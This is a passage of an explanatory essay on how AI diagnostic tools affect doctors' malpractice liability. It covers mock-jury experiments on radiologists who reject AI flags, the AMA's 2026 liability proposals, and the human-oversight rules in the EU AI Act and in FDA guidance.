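Fewer participants sided against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. This makes sense, because jurors know in hindsight that the patient had a bleed and that the AI was right, while the radiologist knew only that a tool which sometimes raises false alarms had raised an alarm. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on a similar problem that predates AI, which is that jurors can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, and then find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing it.

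The choice of error rate matters. The embolism tool in the earlier example had a specificity of 86%, which a juror might take to mean that 14% of its flags are wrong. If 15% of patients have a clot, 47% of its flags are wrong. A radiologist defending her decision to reject a flag would want the jury to hear the second figure. But neither figure shows whether she examined the flagged area before rejecting it, so the 47% figure could help a careless radiologist as much as a careful one.

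### Reading the scan a second time

The same research group then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects jurors' judgement. In the experiment, published in Nature Health in 2026 and described by Penn State, 282 participants read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a brain scan that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

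The patient suffered the same harm either way. Doctors treated a suspected stroke with a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53% after the two readings. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

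The two versions differed in both the number and order of readings. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for extra effort, for forming an independent view before seeing the AI's result, or for both. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would help separate these explanations. The distinction matters to hospitals because an independent first reading followed by a brief check of the flagged area takes less time than two full readings.

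A second reading also protects the radiologist more clearly than the patient. In the experiment, it changed the verdict of about one participant in five, although the diagnosis stayed the same. About half of the participants still found a breach after two readings. If a hospital required second readings mainly as a legal defence, radiologists could do them carelessly and catch no more errors.

### When the doctor follows harmful advice

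In both studies, the radiologist missed something. Neither included a case in which a radiologist accepted a false alarm and exposed a healthy patient to harmful treatment. The experiment by Tacconelli and colleagues comes closer, although it concerned treatment, not diagnosis. It repeated and extended *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a study of 2,000 US adults.

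Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 US lay people, 1,358 German lay people and 248 German physicians, who took part in 2023 and 2024.

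The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, which makes it easier to see the effect of the AI's advice.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US lay people | German physicians | German lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

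(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

Among US lay people, the AI's agreement with the doctor added 0.42 points, whichever dose the patient received. Among German physicians, the effect was clear only for the nonstandard dose, at 0.76 points. Their views matter because physicians like them serve as experts in German malpractice cases, but this sample came from only four academic hospitals.

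Doctors who gave a nonstandard dose were judged less harshly, on average, if they had followed the AI's advice than if they had gone against it. These results weigh against legal scholars' concern that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. If the same holds for diagnosis, a doctor who makes a mistake by following a tool will be judged less harshly than one who makes the same mistake against its advice.

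The effect was modest, however. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so even doctors who rejected standard advice seemed fairly reasonable to most participants. In the radiology cases, by contrast, most participants thought the doctor who contradicted the AI had failed in their duty. The questions were different, and jurors may also be more forgiving about a choice of dose than about a bleed visible on a scan.

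### How liability could change decisions

The formula for the treatment threshold can show how such judgements might influence a doctor. The same reasoning applies to ordering a follow-up scan. Let *B* be the benefit of the scan to a patient with the disease and *H* its harm to a patient without it. Now add *L*, the loss the doctor expects to suffer personally if she rejects a flag and the patient turns out to have the disease:

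$$p^{*} = \frac{H}{H + B + L}$$

If *B* is ten times *H* and the doctor ignores her own liability, she should order the scan when the probability of disease is above 9%. If she gives her own expected loss as much weight as the patient's benefit, the threshold falls to 4.8%. Suppose she examines a flagged image and puts the probability of disease at 6%. She would send the patient home if she ignored her liability, but she orders the scan because she counts it. If another patient has the same 6% probability but no flag, *L* may be smaller and she may still not order the scan.

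The embolism tool in the earlier example wrongly flagged 119 of every 1,000 patients. A radiologist who recognised every false alarm, but still ordered another test each time to protect herself, would order 119 unnecessary tests. Her reports might also make the tool look more useful than it was, since she would seldom reject a flag outright. Bernstein raised this concern about "defensive medicine" with Bettelheim, but his experiments didn't measure it.

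Liability can encourage radiologists to accept "normal" results as well as flags. Jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality, so a "normal" result gives a radiologist some legal cover for agreeing with it, and perhaps less reason to search the scan thoroughly. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could later find them, so a radiologist might prefer not to have the tool.

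How strongly doctors respond to any of this is uncertain. Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year* reports an American Medical Association (AMA) survey in which 1.8% of physicians had been sued in the past year and 28.7% at some point in their careers. The yearly risk is low, but a doctor may reasonably give a lot of weight to the risk over a career. The best evidence so far that accountability affects how clinicians respond to flags comes from the interviews with NHS radiographers, who went along with some flags they doubted.

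### From mock juries to real courts

Participants in these experiments read a short summary and answered alone. Real jurors hear witnesses, see the images and deliberate, and they must consider both whether the doctor was careless and whether the mistake caused the injury. Many claims are settled or dropped before a jury hears them.

Deliberation could widen or narrow the 22-point gap between one reading and two, which was found in individual jurors. If each of 12 jurors independently had a 75% chance of favouring the patient, as after a single reading, at least seven would favour the patient at the outset in about 95% of juries. With the 53% found after two readings, that would happen in about 47% of juries. If the initial majority usually prevailed, a second reading would help the radiologist more than the 22-point gap suggests. But a persuasive expert who explained false alarms to the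 jury might remove most of the difference.

Experts told Bettelheim that there are few established precedents for how AI changes a radiologist's liability, and his article describes no verdict in such a case. Lawsuits over new technology can take years to appear. In a study of Cook County, Illinois, cited in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Berlin found that the first lawsuit came more than 10 years after the introduction of ultrasound, 8 years after CT and 4 years after MRI. So neither the lack of precedents nor the mock verdicts establish how high the legal risk is.

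### The AMA's proposal

The AMA wants to change the law before such cases accumulate. On 9 November 2026, its House of Delegates adopted a policy on liability, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy's main positions are that doctors should not be liable for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice, and that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that the association is seeking federal and state legislation.

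One objection to shielding doctors from lawsuits is that a doctor who can't be sued has less reason to check. Protecting doctors who reject AI advice would reduce the pressure to accept doubtful flags, which should make it easier for them to rely on the tool selectively. But if the protection covered every rejection, it would also cover a radiologist who dismissed all flags without looking. A law could avoid this by protecting only doctors who had reviewed the case and recorded a reason, though that would add paperwork and might lead doctors to write stock phrases instead of checking properly.

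The second part could weaken the incentive to catch a tool's mistakes, because the vendor would pay for some of them. The effect depends on what "defective" means. A tool with a sensitivity of 88% misses 12% of cases even when it works as its maker promised. If those misses don't count as defects, the doctor remains responsible for them and still has a reason to check. If they do count, vendors would be liable for ordinary diagnostic errors and might respond by lowering their alert thresholds, which would cause more false alarms.

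There is also a case for moving some liability to vendors, because they know more about a tool's weaknesses than its users do and only they can correct it. But people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim.

In October the AMA published a framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On this principle, a vendor should answer for a flaw it concealed, a hospital for setting the wrong threshold, and a radiologist for a flag she never opened.

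Contracts can undo such a division of liability. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA is also targeting vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover the other's losses. A hospital that signed one could end up paying for a vendor's mistake.

### What EU and US rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what human oversight of a high-risk AI system involves. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

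- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or override its output;
- interrupt its operation.

Another article requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clinician must therefore be free to reject a result, but the law doesn't specify how often she should check or how much evidence she needs. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since the physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice from an LLM after 20 hours of training.

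These duties don't apply yet. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and so to most diagnostic tools.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its oversight on whether software counts as a medical device. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains when software for health professionals falls outside that category. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the data the software uses, how its algorithm works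 and how well it performed in validation. The FDA also said in the revision that it would not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Independent review is a condition for exempting a product from device regulation, not a general duty on doctors. Software that analyses medical images is regulated as a device however well its output is explained. The condition also suits urgent warnings such as sepsis alerts poorly, because they leave little time for review. It is most relevant to software that suggests diagnoses from written information, but doctors may be unable to review the real basis of an LLM's recommendation, because its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

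US states are adding their own rules. California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI tools, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. State medical boards, which license doctors, began work on recommendations in October 2026.

### Whether clinicians have the data

A clinician cannot understand a tool's limits, as Article 14 of the AI Act envisages, without knowing how often it is wrong and for which patients. The Act requires makers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. Those instructions go to the hospital, but nothing guarantees that they reach the doctor using the tool. At the Singapore clinic, many doctors accepted the program's validation without checking it.

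The AMA's demands suggest that the supply of data is also poor in the United States. An earlier AMA policy called for clinical AI tools to come with safety and efficacy data. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the association called for validation standards and regular audits in 2026. The AMA now wants laws that require companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

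Even with full disclosure by the maker, doctors could not be sure how accurate a tool is for their own patients, because accuracy can change from one hospital to another, as the Epic sepsis model's did. Many of the hospitals covered by Chow and colleagues' interviews did little monitoring that could show this.

The same figures could matter in court. If a radiologist's hospital has found that half of the tool's flags are wrong, she can give the jury the kind of information that made jurors more lenient in the experiment. If the hospital has found that 95% are right, rejecting one without a good reason will be harder to defend. If the hospital hasn't checked, she can offer only the maker's figure, and the patient's lawyer can ask how she decided which flags to ignore.
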